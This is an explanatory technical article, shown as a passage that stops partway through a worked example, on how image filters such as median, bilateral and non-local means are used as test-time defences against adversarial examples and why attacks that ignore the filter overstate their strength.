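# Test-time smoothing defences against adversarial examples, and how they are tested

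## Adversarial examples, white-box attacks and defences at test time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can alter the label that a neural network assigns. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They showed randomly chosen photographs that a network called AlexNet recognised correctly, beside near-identical copies that it labelled "ostrich" in every case. A fairly large fraction of such examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

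A test-time smoothing defence is meant to remove the effect of an adversarial change to an image without altering the trained network. It blurs, filters or denoises the image, or averages the network's predictions over noisy copies of it. Such defences are simple, and many scored well in the papers that proposed them. How strong this evidence is depends on how large a change the attacker could make, what the attacker was trying to achieve, and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

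### What the network computes, and why small changes add up

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the list has 150,528 numbers. This size is common for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logit for image $x$ and class $i$ as $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function rescales the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest one.

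The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network, with weights $\theta$, does on image $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, how fast the loss would rise as that number increases. The routine that computes gradients for training also computes this one in a single backward pass.

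In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why tiny changes are enough to fool a neural network. If a score is linear, $w^\top x$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. With $n$ = 150,528 and both $\varepsilon$ and $m$ at 0.01, the score rises by about 15, even though each input moves by only 0.01. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

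Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation changes a classifier's output far less, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and about half were still classified correctly. Their adversarial examples, with distortions of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial perturbations may look like noise, but they differ from the kind of noise that engineers designed smoothing filters to remove.

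### Measuring the change

Researchers measure the size of a change $\delta$ with one of three norms:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, however much they differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit.

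The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Most budgets in this field use the $L_\infty$ norm and are given on one of two scales. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. On the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, or between two and three brightness steps, 0.031 is about 8/255, and 0.05 is about 12.8/255. The scale needs checking each time, because some networks convert pixels differently. In the well-known ImageNet picture by Goodfellow and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ = 0.007 is one brightness step after the network's conversion, whereas one step on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.0039.

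A budget in one norm does not convert neatly into a budget in another. A change of 0.01 to every value of a 224 by 224 image has an $L_2$ size of 3.9, but an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 3.9 could use it all on a few dozen pixels. None of the three norms matches human perception exactly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits fit real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. They also point out that an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

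### Attacks that use the whole budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper as the linear argument, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It needs only one gradient computation, and on MNIST with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 it made one network misclassify 89.4% of images. But it relies on the gradient at the starting point holding across the whole step. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack in a test.

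Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size $\alpha$,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\Pi$, the projection, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one.

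Suppose the budget is 0.01, the step size is 0.0025, and one colour value in the original image is 0.500. This value can range from 0.490 to 0.510. After a few steps it is 0.509. The attacker runs the current image through the network and computes the gradient, which is 0.0003 for this value. Only the sign of the gradient matters. It is positive, so the value increases by 0.0025 to 0.5115, and the projection then brings it back to the limit of 0.510. Another value started at 0.200, is now 0.198 and has a negative gradient, so it drops to 0.1955, which is within its limits. A value that started at 0.995 cannot go above 1, the maximum pixel value. The attacker updates all 150,528 values at once in this way, and the next step starts from the new image.

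PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers run it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested plain networks and networks trained against PGD, none with a filter in front.

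### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), searches for the smallest change to an image, in $L_2$ distance, that changes its label, with no fixed limit on its size. For a linear classifier with two classes that outputs the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest step to the decision boundary is $r = -f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. For a neural network, DeepFool uses a linear approximation around the current image, steps to the nearest of the resulting boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, the average change was 0.27% of the image's $L_2$ norm, compared with 3.5% for FGSM.

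The attack by Carlini and Wagner also minimises the change, but steers towards a chosen wrong class $t$. Its $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the logit of class $t$ approaches the largest of the other logits. It reaches its minimum when the logit of $t$ exceeds that value by $\kappa$, so $\kappa = 0$ requires only a tie, and a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest $c$ that still works. The resulting changes can be so small that rounding to whole brightness steps undoes the effect of some of them, and the attack then needs a short further search to restore it. The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation. The new attacks succeeded on every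 image, even though this way of retraining networks had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The difference between the two families is easy to state. PGD fixes the size of the change and makes the loss as large as it can:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack try to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls these minimum-norm attacks, and calls attacks that set a limit on the change in advance fixed-budget attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran both kinds against MobileNet, a small network, on 100 ImageNet images. Their figures show how much the resulting adversarial examples differ between the two kinds. The basic iterative method in the second row is PGD without the random start.

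| Attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Pixels changed | Confidence in wrong label | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.008 | 3.01 | 99.4% | 64.0% | 0.02 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.004 | 1.41 | 98.4% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 0.027 | 0.73 | 98.4% | 79.6% | 60.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.019 | 0.67 | 32.3% | 76.3% | 20.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0.898 | 6.83 | 0.3% | 91.8% | 608 |

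The iterative fixed-budget attack made the network misclassify images with almost complete confidence. DeepFool and the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack used about half the $L_2$ distance and produced much less confident errors, as expected for images just across the decision boundary. Smoothing may move such images back across the boundary, so success against DeepFool, or against Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, is probably weaker evidence for a defence than equal success against PGD.

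A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy at one budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. Sorting those distances produces the whole curve of accuracy against budget from a single run. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tuned a fast minimum-norm attack and retested 12 robust models with it. They consider the curve a more complete evaluation than accuracy at a single budget.

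### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker picked. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both versions of FGSM. The untargeted version adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$ to the input to move away from the true label $y$, and the targeted version subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t))$ to move towards the target $t$.

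Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. A targeted result is therefore more impressive from an attacker, particularly on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet for this reason in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and added that "for a defender, the harder task is to argue robustness to untargeted attacks". A defence that resists every untargeted attack within the perturbation budget also resists every targeted one, but the reverse does not hold. A defence might stop all attacks that target the label "ostrich" and still be vulnerable to attacks that produce any of the 998 other wrong labels.

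Untargeted attacks usually lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of a chosen wrong class. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds adversarial examples that a single untargeted run misses. AutoAttack, the four-attack ensemble from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two of its attacks in targeted form, although any wrong answer counts as a success.

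### Two meanings of "white-box"

If $f$ is the trained classifier and $h$ is the smoothing step, the defended classifier is $f(h(x))$. This notation comes from *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (Tang, Fan and Yezzi, 2019). Other papers use the same letters differently. For example, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses $h(g(x))$, where $h$ is the classifier. A good smoothing step should restore the original classification of an attacked image $\hat{x}$, so that $f(h(\hat{x})) = f(x)$, and preserve the classification of a clean image $x$, so that $f(h(x)) = f(x)$.

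A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. With a filter in front, that description fits two quite different attackers.

One kind of attacker knows the network $f$ but not the filter $h$. The attacker runs PGD on the network alone, and the tester then passes the finished images through the filter. Tang and colleagues ran their "white-box untargeted" attacks this way, with PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and 0.05. Xu and colleagues also described an adversary who uses white-box techniques but is unaware of the filter. Guo and colleagues called this setup "gray-box", and others call it static or oblivious, but "defence-unaware" is the plainest name.

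The other attacker knows both $f$ and $h$ and computes the attack on the two combined. Athalye and colleagues reserve "white-box" for this case, and allow the defender to hide only the outcome of random choices made at test time. Most papers call this kind of defence-aware attack adaptive. If the filter has no usable gradient, the attacker can estimate one with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and if the filter makes random choices, with expectation over transformation (EOT).

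The gap between the two runs in one direction only. Let $\delta_f$ be the perturbation that the defence-unaware attacker finds. It lies within the budget, so the defence-aware attacker could have chosen it too, and

$$L(f(h(x+\delta_f)), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(h(x+\delta)), y).$$

Accuracy against a defence-unaware attack can therefore overstate the robustness of the defended classifier but never understate it. The inequality does not determine the size of the overstatement, and sometimes a defence-aware attack removes all of the measured accuracy. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini attacked two published defences that alter or denoise the image before classification. Using full knowledge of both defences, they reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, which was smaller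 than the original papers had considered.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security research, is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works and to keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it without exceptions. They call withstanding an attacker who does not know about the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" and do not take it as a sign that the defence will hold later. This standard seems right for any claim about security. A defence-unaware test is still useful for measuring how a given filter acts on a given set of perturbed images, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of robustness.

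### Retraining the network instead

The main alternative to filtering is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. It looks for weights that solve $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximum and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the other defences they tried but could not overturn that result.

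Adversarial training requires retraining the network. Xu and colleagues put the computation at twice that of ordinary training or more, and the method also needs the training data and a guess at the kind of attack to come. Tang and colleagues consider classifiers that have already been deployed or cannot feasibly be retrained. An operator can still put a filter in front of such a model. The filter needs no access to the weights, works with any classifier that accepts images, and can also be used with an adversarially trained network.

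However, smoothing is applied to every image, and most images that reach a deployed classifier don't come from attackers. Carlini and colleagues observe that where attacks are rare and their consequences mild, any loss of accuracy on clean images may be too much. Tang and colleagues suggest placing a detector before the filter so that images that look legitimate skip the smoothing.

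## Image filters as a defence, 2017 to 2018

Engineers and photographers had long used smoothing filters, mostly to remove sensor noise and grain. In 2017 and 2018, several groups tried the same filters as a defence, smoothing each image before classifying it. They found that if the attacker didn't know about the filter, it could restore the correct label on many attacked images, and on most of them for some attacks. Defence-aware attacks overturned the best-known of these results within about a year. The filters stayed in use, however, and later experiments are hard to follow without knowing how each filter works.

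### How the filters work

The value of pixel $p$ is $I(p)$, and $S$ is a small square window of pixels around $p$. Most of these filters treat the red, green and blue values of a colour image separately.

The mean filter replaces each pixel with the plain average of its window:

$$\text{mean}(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} I(q).$$

The width of a mean filter's window, usually called the kernel size, determines how strongly it smooths an image. The filter preserves the average brightness of an area but blurs every edge.

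A Gaussian filter also averages, but gives nearby pixels more weight. To filter pixel $p$, it gives each pixel $q$ the weight $G_\sigma(\|p-q\|) = \exp(-\|p-q\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ and divides the weighted sum of pixel values by the total of the weights. The parameter $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets the filter's strength. The filter preserves broad shapes but still blurs edges.

The median filter sorts the values in the window and takes the middle one, $\text{median}\{I(q) : q \in S\}$. The window size again sets the filter's strength. If a window straddles an edge, the middle value comes from whichever side has more pixels, so the filter adds no in-between shade and the edge stays sharp. A 2×2 window has no central pixel and no single middle value, so Xu and colleagues treat the lower-right pixel as the centre and take the larger of the two middle values.

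A bilateral filter weights each neighbour by its distance and also by how much its value differs:

$$BF(p) = \frac{\sum_{q \in S} w_q\, I(q)}{\sum_{q \in S} w_q}, \qquad w_q = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{(I(p)-I(q))^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right).$$

The first factor of $w_q$ weights each neighbour by distance, and the second by difference in value. The window size and the two $\sigma$ values control how strongly the filter smooths. On the 0 to 255 scale with $\sigma_r = 25$, a neighbour that differs by 6 gets a difference weight of 0.97, while one that differs by 155 gets about five billionths. The filter therefore preserves strong edges, because pixels on the far side contribute almost nothing.

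Non-local means compares whole patches instead of single pixels:

$$NL(p) = \frac{1}{Z(p)} \sum_{q} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|N_p - N_q\|^2}{h^2}\right) I(q).$$

Here $N_p$ is the small square patch around $p$, $Z(p)$ is the sum of the weights, and $h$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Matching patches need not be close together, so the filter can use one part of a brick wall to remove noise from another. It preserves edges and repeated texture. Practical versions search a limited area. Xu and colleagues used an 11×11 search window, 3×3 patches and a strength of 4.

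Two of the filters work in many small steps. If every pixel moves slightly towards the average of its immediate neighbours, again and again, brightness spreads through the image as heat spreads through a metal plate. The heat equation, $I_t = \Delta I$, describes this. $I_t$ is the rate at which pixel values change, and the Laplacian $\Delta I$ measures how far a pixel lies below its surroundings. Running the equation for a time $t$ has the same effect as a Gaussian filter with $\sigma = \sqrt{2t}$. Perona-Malik anisotropic diffusion slows the flow wherever the image is steep:

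$$I_t = \mathrm{div}\big(c\,\nabla I\big), \qquad c = e^{-(\|\nabla I\|/K)^2} \;\text{ or }\; c = \frac{1}{1 + (\|\nabla I\|/K)^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla I$ is the slope of brightness across the picture, not the gradient of the network's loss. With the second formula for $c$, diffusion runs at half speed where the slope equals $K$ and at a tenth of full speed where it equals $3K$. $K$ therefore determines which slopes count as edges, and the number of iterations determines the strength of the smoothing.

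Modified curvature motion dates from 1998. Yezzi, in *Projected Mean Curvature Smoothing for Vector-Valued Imagery*, treats a greyscale image as a landscape whose height is the brightness. Noise then appears as small, sharply curved bumps. Mean curvature motion moves each point of a surface at a speed that depends on how sharply the surface bends there, so it flattens these bumps quickly. But it also pulls the top and bottom of a cliff apart, which widens edges in the image. Yezzi's remedy was to allow only vertical movement:

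$$I_t = \frac{\Delta I + k^2\left(I_x^2 I_{yy} - 2 I_x I_y I_{xy} + I_y^2 I_{xx}\right)}{\left(1 + k^2\|\nabla I\|^2\right)^2},$$

where subscripts $x$ and $y$ mark derivatives across and down the image. As $k$ approaches zero this becomes the heat equation. A large $k$ preserves edges much better and works more slowly. On a scan of a spine, Yezzi compared 50 and 100 iterations at $k = 0.2$ with 250 and 500 at $k = 1$, and the images made with the larger $k$ kept clearly sharper edges. A colour image becomes a surface in five dimensions, two for position and three for colour, so the filter can smooth all three channels together. For a given $k$, the number of iterations sets the strength.

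Total variation minimisation searches for a new image $z$ that stays close to the input $x$ while its neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible:

$$\min_z \|z - x\|_2 + \lambda\, TV_p(z),$$

$$TV_p(z) = \sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{i} \|z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k)\|_p + \sum_{j}\|z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k)\|_p\Big].$$

The sums run over colour channels $k$, rows $i$ and columns $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. A rise in brightness from 0 to 200 adds the same amount to the total whether it happens in one step or over ten pixels, so blurring an edge does not reduce the total. A fine ripple adds to the total at every pixel, so the minimisation removes it.

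### Sparse and dense changes

$L_0$ attacks change only a few pixels. Suppose that every pixel in a 3×3 patch has the value 100, and an attacker sets one of them to 255. The median of the nine values is still 100, so a median filter removes the change. The mean is about 117, and because the altered pixel falls into nine different windows, a mean filter leaves a smaller error in nine pixels.

Suppose the attacker instead adds or subtracts 3 at every pixel in a checkerboard pattern, so that a 3×3 window holds five pixels of 103 and four of 97. The mean is 100.3, close to the original 100, while the median is 103. The next window along holds five 97s and four 103s, so its median is 97. A 3×3 median filter therefore reproduces this checkerboard exactly. For any pattern of 103s and 97s, the median is also 103 or 97, so the filter can rearrange the pattern, but every pixel still differs from the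 original by 3. FGSM produces changes like this in flat areas because it moves every value by the full budget.

The edge-preserving filters smooth the checkerboard but barely change the single bright pixel. A bilateral filter with $\sigma_r = 25$ and equal distance weights lowers the central 103 to 100.4 but leaves the 255 unchanged, because no neighbour has a similar value. One Perona-Malik step of size 0.1, with $K = 20$ and the second formula for $c$, lowers the 103 to 100.8 but the 255 only to 254. Non-local means has the same difficulty with the bright pixel, since few other patches contain a matching one.

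### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues first posted in 2017 and presented at a security conference in February 2018, made filters popular as a defence. They took the first 100 ImageNet validation images that MobileNet classified correctly, ran nine attacks on the undefended network, and then passed the resulting images through each filter. FGSM, BIM (the basic iterative method) and DeepFool were untargeted. The other six were targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks in three norms, aimed either at the next class in the list or at the class the network considered least likely.

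A cruder operation, tested alongside the smoothing filters, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, about 17 brightness steps apart, and rounding removes most small changes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is for the next-class target and the second for the least likely class.

| Attack | No filter | 4-bit colour | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | Non-local means |
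|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 5 | 22 | 33 | 10 |
| BIM | 0 | 4 | 28 | 41 | 25 |
| DeepFool | 11 | 44 | 72 | 66 | 57 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0 / 0 | 66 / 79 | 75 / 81 | 73 / 76 | 77 / 82 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 10 / 3 | 84 / 82 | 81 / 84 | 77 / 79 | 87 / 86 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0 / 0 | 38 / 67 | 85 / 85 | 81 / 79 | 43 / 47 |
| All nine attacks | 2.78 | 52.11 | 68.11 | 67.22 | 57.11 |
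| Clean images | 69.70 | 68.00 | 65.40 | 62.10 | 65.40 |

The 2×2 median filter did best overall. It raised accuracy across all attacks from 2.78% to 68.11% and cut accuracy on clean images from 69.70% to 65.40%. These two results are not directly comparable, because the attacked set contained only images that MobileNet had originally classified correctly, while the clean set also included images it had misclassified.

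The $L_0$ row fits the example of the single bright pixel. The 2×2 median restored 85% of the $L_0$ images, compared with 43% and 47% for non-local means. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where the median restored 85% to 88% and non-local means restored 11%.

The overall figure of 68.11% depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because six of the nine are versions of Carlini-Wagner. The 2×2 median averages 41% over the three untargeted attacks. The wider 3×3 window did better against FGSM and BIM but worse against every other attack, and it reduced clean accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the 2×2 window. The best window size therefore depended on the attack, which an operator normally doesn't know in advance.

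### Why BIM survived the filter

The 2×2 median filter restored 81% to 84% of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ images but only 28% of the BIM images, though both attacks spread small changes over much of the picture. The usual explanation is that Carlini-Wagner images lie just past the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can push them back, while BIM keeps raising the loss and leaves the image deep inside the wrong region. MobileNet was much more confident in its wrong answers on BIM images than on Carlini-Wagner images, which fits this explanation.

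Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) had already given this reason in a short note that May, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. They observed that the attacks were easy to undo partly because they changed the images so little. Their results also help to rule out another explanation, that the Carlini-Wagner images were easier to repair because the attacks were targeted. The 2×2 median filter raised accuracy on untargeted versions from 0% to at least 81% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10, and results for targeted versions were similar. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, found the same gap using only untargeted attacks on a different network, ResNet-50. Their wavelet filter, which splits an image into patterns of different scales and shrinks the faint ones, restored 95.4% of Carlini-Wagner images and 31.2%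 of images from the iterative sign method.

The size of the change does not explain the gap by itself. The $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attack on the least likely class changed images more than BIM did, with an average $L_2$ distance of 1.91 compared with 1.41, but the median filter still restored 81% of them. Confidence in the wrong label doesn't fully explain the gap either, because FGSM left the network only 64% confident but the filter restored just 22% of its images. How improbable the attack makes the correct label may matter more. FGSM and BIM push its probability down as far as they can, while a Carlini-Wagner attack only needs to make another label more probable, which can leave the correct one a close second. Prakash and colleagues found that the original label often stayed among the network's top five after an attack. But Xu and colleagues did not report the correct label's rank for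 each attack, and they left the weak results on FGSM and BIM as an open problem.

An attacker who did not know about the filter could have beaten it on 72% of these images just by choosing BIM, which was also much faster than the other attack.

### Filters as a detector

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a filter as a defence on its own. They pointed out that an attacker who knew about 1-bit rounding could make an image using only the pixel values 0.49 and 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but the filter would round it to whatever black-and-white image the attacker had chosen.

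They proposed instead to classify each image before and after filtering and to reject it if the answers differ too much. With $g(x)$ as the network's list of class probabilities, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{filtered}})\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences, which lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a clean photograph gets probabilities of 0.80 for "dog", 0.10 for "fox" and 0.10 for everything else, and after filtering these become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The score is 0.2. An attacked version might start at 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 and return to the same filtered values, for a score of 1.4.

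When the detector applies several filters, it uses the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. The best combination for ImageNet was 5-bit colour, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.21. It caught 85.94% of successful adversarial examples overall, but only 64% of those from BIM and 43% of those from FGSM.

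A detector has the advantage that images which pass keep their original, unfiltered classification. However, it also raises false alarms, and the ImageNet detector did so on 8.33% of held-out clean images. If one image in a thousand came from an attacker, that rate would produce about 83 false alarms for each attack. In 2017, He and colleagues had also defeated an earlier version of the detector with a defence-aware attack.

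### Rebuilding the image

In 2017, Guo and colleagues wanted transformations that would be hard to attack even if the attacker knew about them. They argued that a median filter was probably a weak defence, because an attacker can compute gradients through it, and that a strong defence should be random and have no usable gradient.

Their version of total variation minimisation first discards about half of the pixel values at random and then rebuilds the picture from the rest:

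$$\min_z \|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, TV_2(z).$$

The random mask $X$ is 1 for values the method keeps and 0 for those it drops, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The paper prints $1 - X$ here, which conflicts with its definition of $X$. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.03. The minimisation fills each gap with whatever makes the picture simplest, so an adversarial change to a dropped value does not affect the result.

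Image quilting replaces the whole picture. Guo and colleagues cut a million 5×5 patches from ImageNet training photographs, covered each incoming image with the closest matches, and joined the patches along seams chosen to hide the borders. The result contains no pixel that the attacker touched, though the attacker's changes can still affect which patches the method selects. Guo and colleagues also tried a simpler method that takes 30 random 90×90 crops of a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.

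Guo and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, using four untargeted attacks that did not take the transformations into account. The model classified 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly with either total variation minimisation or quilting, and 40% to 60% with averaged crops. Images from one of the attacks, Carlini-Wagner, were somewhat harder to repair than that attack's usual output, because Guo and colleagues enlarged the perturbations to reach set sizes.

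ResNet-50 was trained on randomly cropped photographs but not on quilted images, which gave cropping an advantage that had little to do with removing perturbations. For the same reason, quilting greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, although accuracy with quilting hardly fell as attacks grew stronger.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks. The 90% in their abstract comes from this experiment, so it isn't a result for a test-time defence as defined here. The attacker had also prepared the images against the original network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, still leaving the transformation out of the attack, accuracy dropped to between 31% and 50%, depending on the method and the attack. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues refuted the argument for random, non-differentiable transformations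 with attacks that took them into account.

### Median and bilateral filters in other early defences

A defence using a simple median filter came fourth of 107 in a public contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The attacks came from other teams, which could not see the defences and had $L_\infty$ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, competing alone as "erko", put a 2×2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks. The entry scored 0.912, where 1 would mean a correct answer on every image under every attack. The best baseline, an adversarially trained network without a filter, scored 0.773.

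It is less clear how much of this was due to the filter. In Berdibekov's own tests at 16/255, the filter changed the error rate of an ordinary network, Inception v4, by five percentage points or less. For a group of four adversarially trained networks, it cut the error rate from 100% to 39% on images made to fool those same networks, but raised it from 29% to 35% on images made to fool ordinary networks. Berdibekov concluded that the filter was probably not cleaning the images at all, and did not explain its effect on adversarially trained networks.

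The contest score is also an average over attacks. Against the most effective attack, the entry classified only 29% of images correctly, and the winning defence, a neural network trained to remove perturbations, classified 12% correctly. Some teams had begun to produce smoothed perturbations that fooled filtered networks 50% to 60% of the time.

Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, chose the bilateral filter because natural images tend to consist of smooth regions with sharp borders, while adversarial changes do not. They first tuned its settings by hand. Windows 3 to 5 pixels wide were enough against attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, while one-step attacks needed 7 pixels and a much larger $\sigma_s$. With these settings, 94% to 99% of attacked images regained their original label. These figures are better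 read as an upper limit on what the filter can do than as results for a defence, since an operator would not know which attack to tune for.

Ratzlaff and Li then trained a small network to choose the settings for each image. With this in front of Inception v3, accuracy on clean images fell from 78.8% to 71.7%, and accuracy on attacked images was between 63% and 72%. Under PGD it was 71.6%, almost the same as on clean images, even though the budget allowed changes of up to 38 brightness steps. This is hard to reconcile with the 25% to 41% that Xu and colleagues' smoothing filters achieved under BIM with far smaller changes. The two studies used different filters and networks, and Ratzlaff and Li varied the settings by image, but they did not report how large the PGD changes actually were.

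Prakash and colleagues compared several filters as the denoising step of their defence, pixel deflection, which first replaces about 100 randomly chosen pixels, mostly away from the main object, with random neighbours. Averaged over six untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, accuracy was 87.5% with wavelet denoising, 84.1% with anisotropic diffusion, 78.1% with a bilateral filter and 77.3% with total variation minimisation. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. They also left out PGD because they said it did not scale well to large images, although it was a standard ImageNet test by 2019. Pixel deflection was one of the two defences that Athalye and Carlini reduced to 0% accuracy in 2018.

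## Attacks computed through the filter, 2017 to 2018

A filter that undoes every attack computed without it can still fail against an attack of the same size computed through it. An example with a six-pixel image shows how.

### A filter on six pixels

Suppose every pixel of a six-pixel image $x$ has a brightness of 0.5, and a linear classifier computes the score $w^\top x - 2.4$ with weights $w = (3, -1, 3, -1, 3, -1)$. The classification is correct if the score is positive. The weights sum to 6, so the clean score is $6 \times 0.5 - 2.4 = 0.6$.

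An ordinary attack with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.11$ darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. The absolute values of the weights sum to 12, so the score falls by $0.11 \times 12 = 1.32$, to $-0.72$. The attacked image is (0.39, 0.61, 0.39, 0.61, 0.39, 0.61).

A mean filter placed in front of the classifier replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. It treats the row as a circle, so the first and last pixels are neighbours. A pixel of 0.39 between two of 0.61 becomes 0.537, and a pixel of 0.61 between two of 0.39 becomes 0.463. The score is now 1.04, higher than for the clean image, so a tester who stopped here would conclude that the defence works perfectly.

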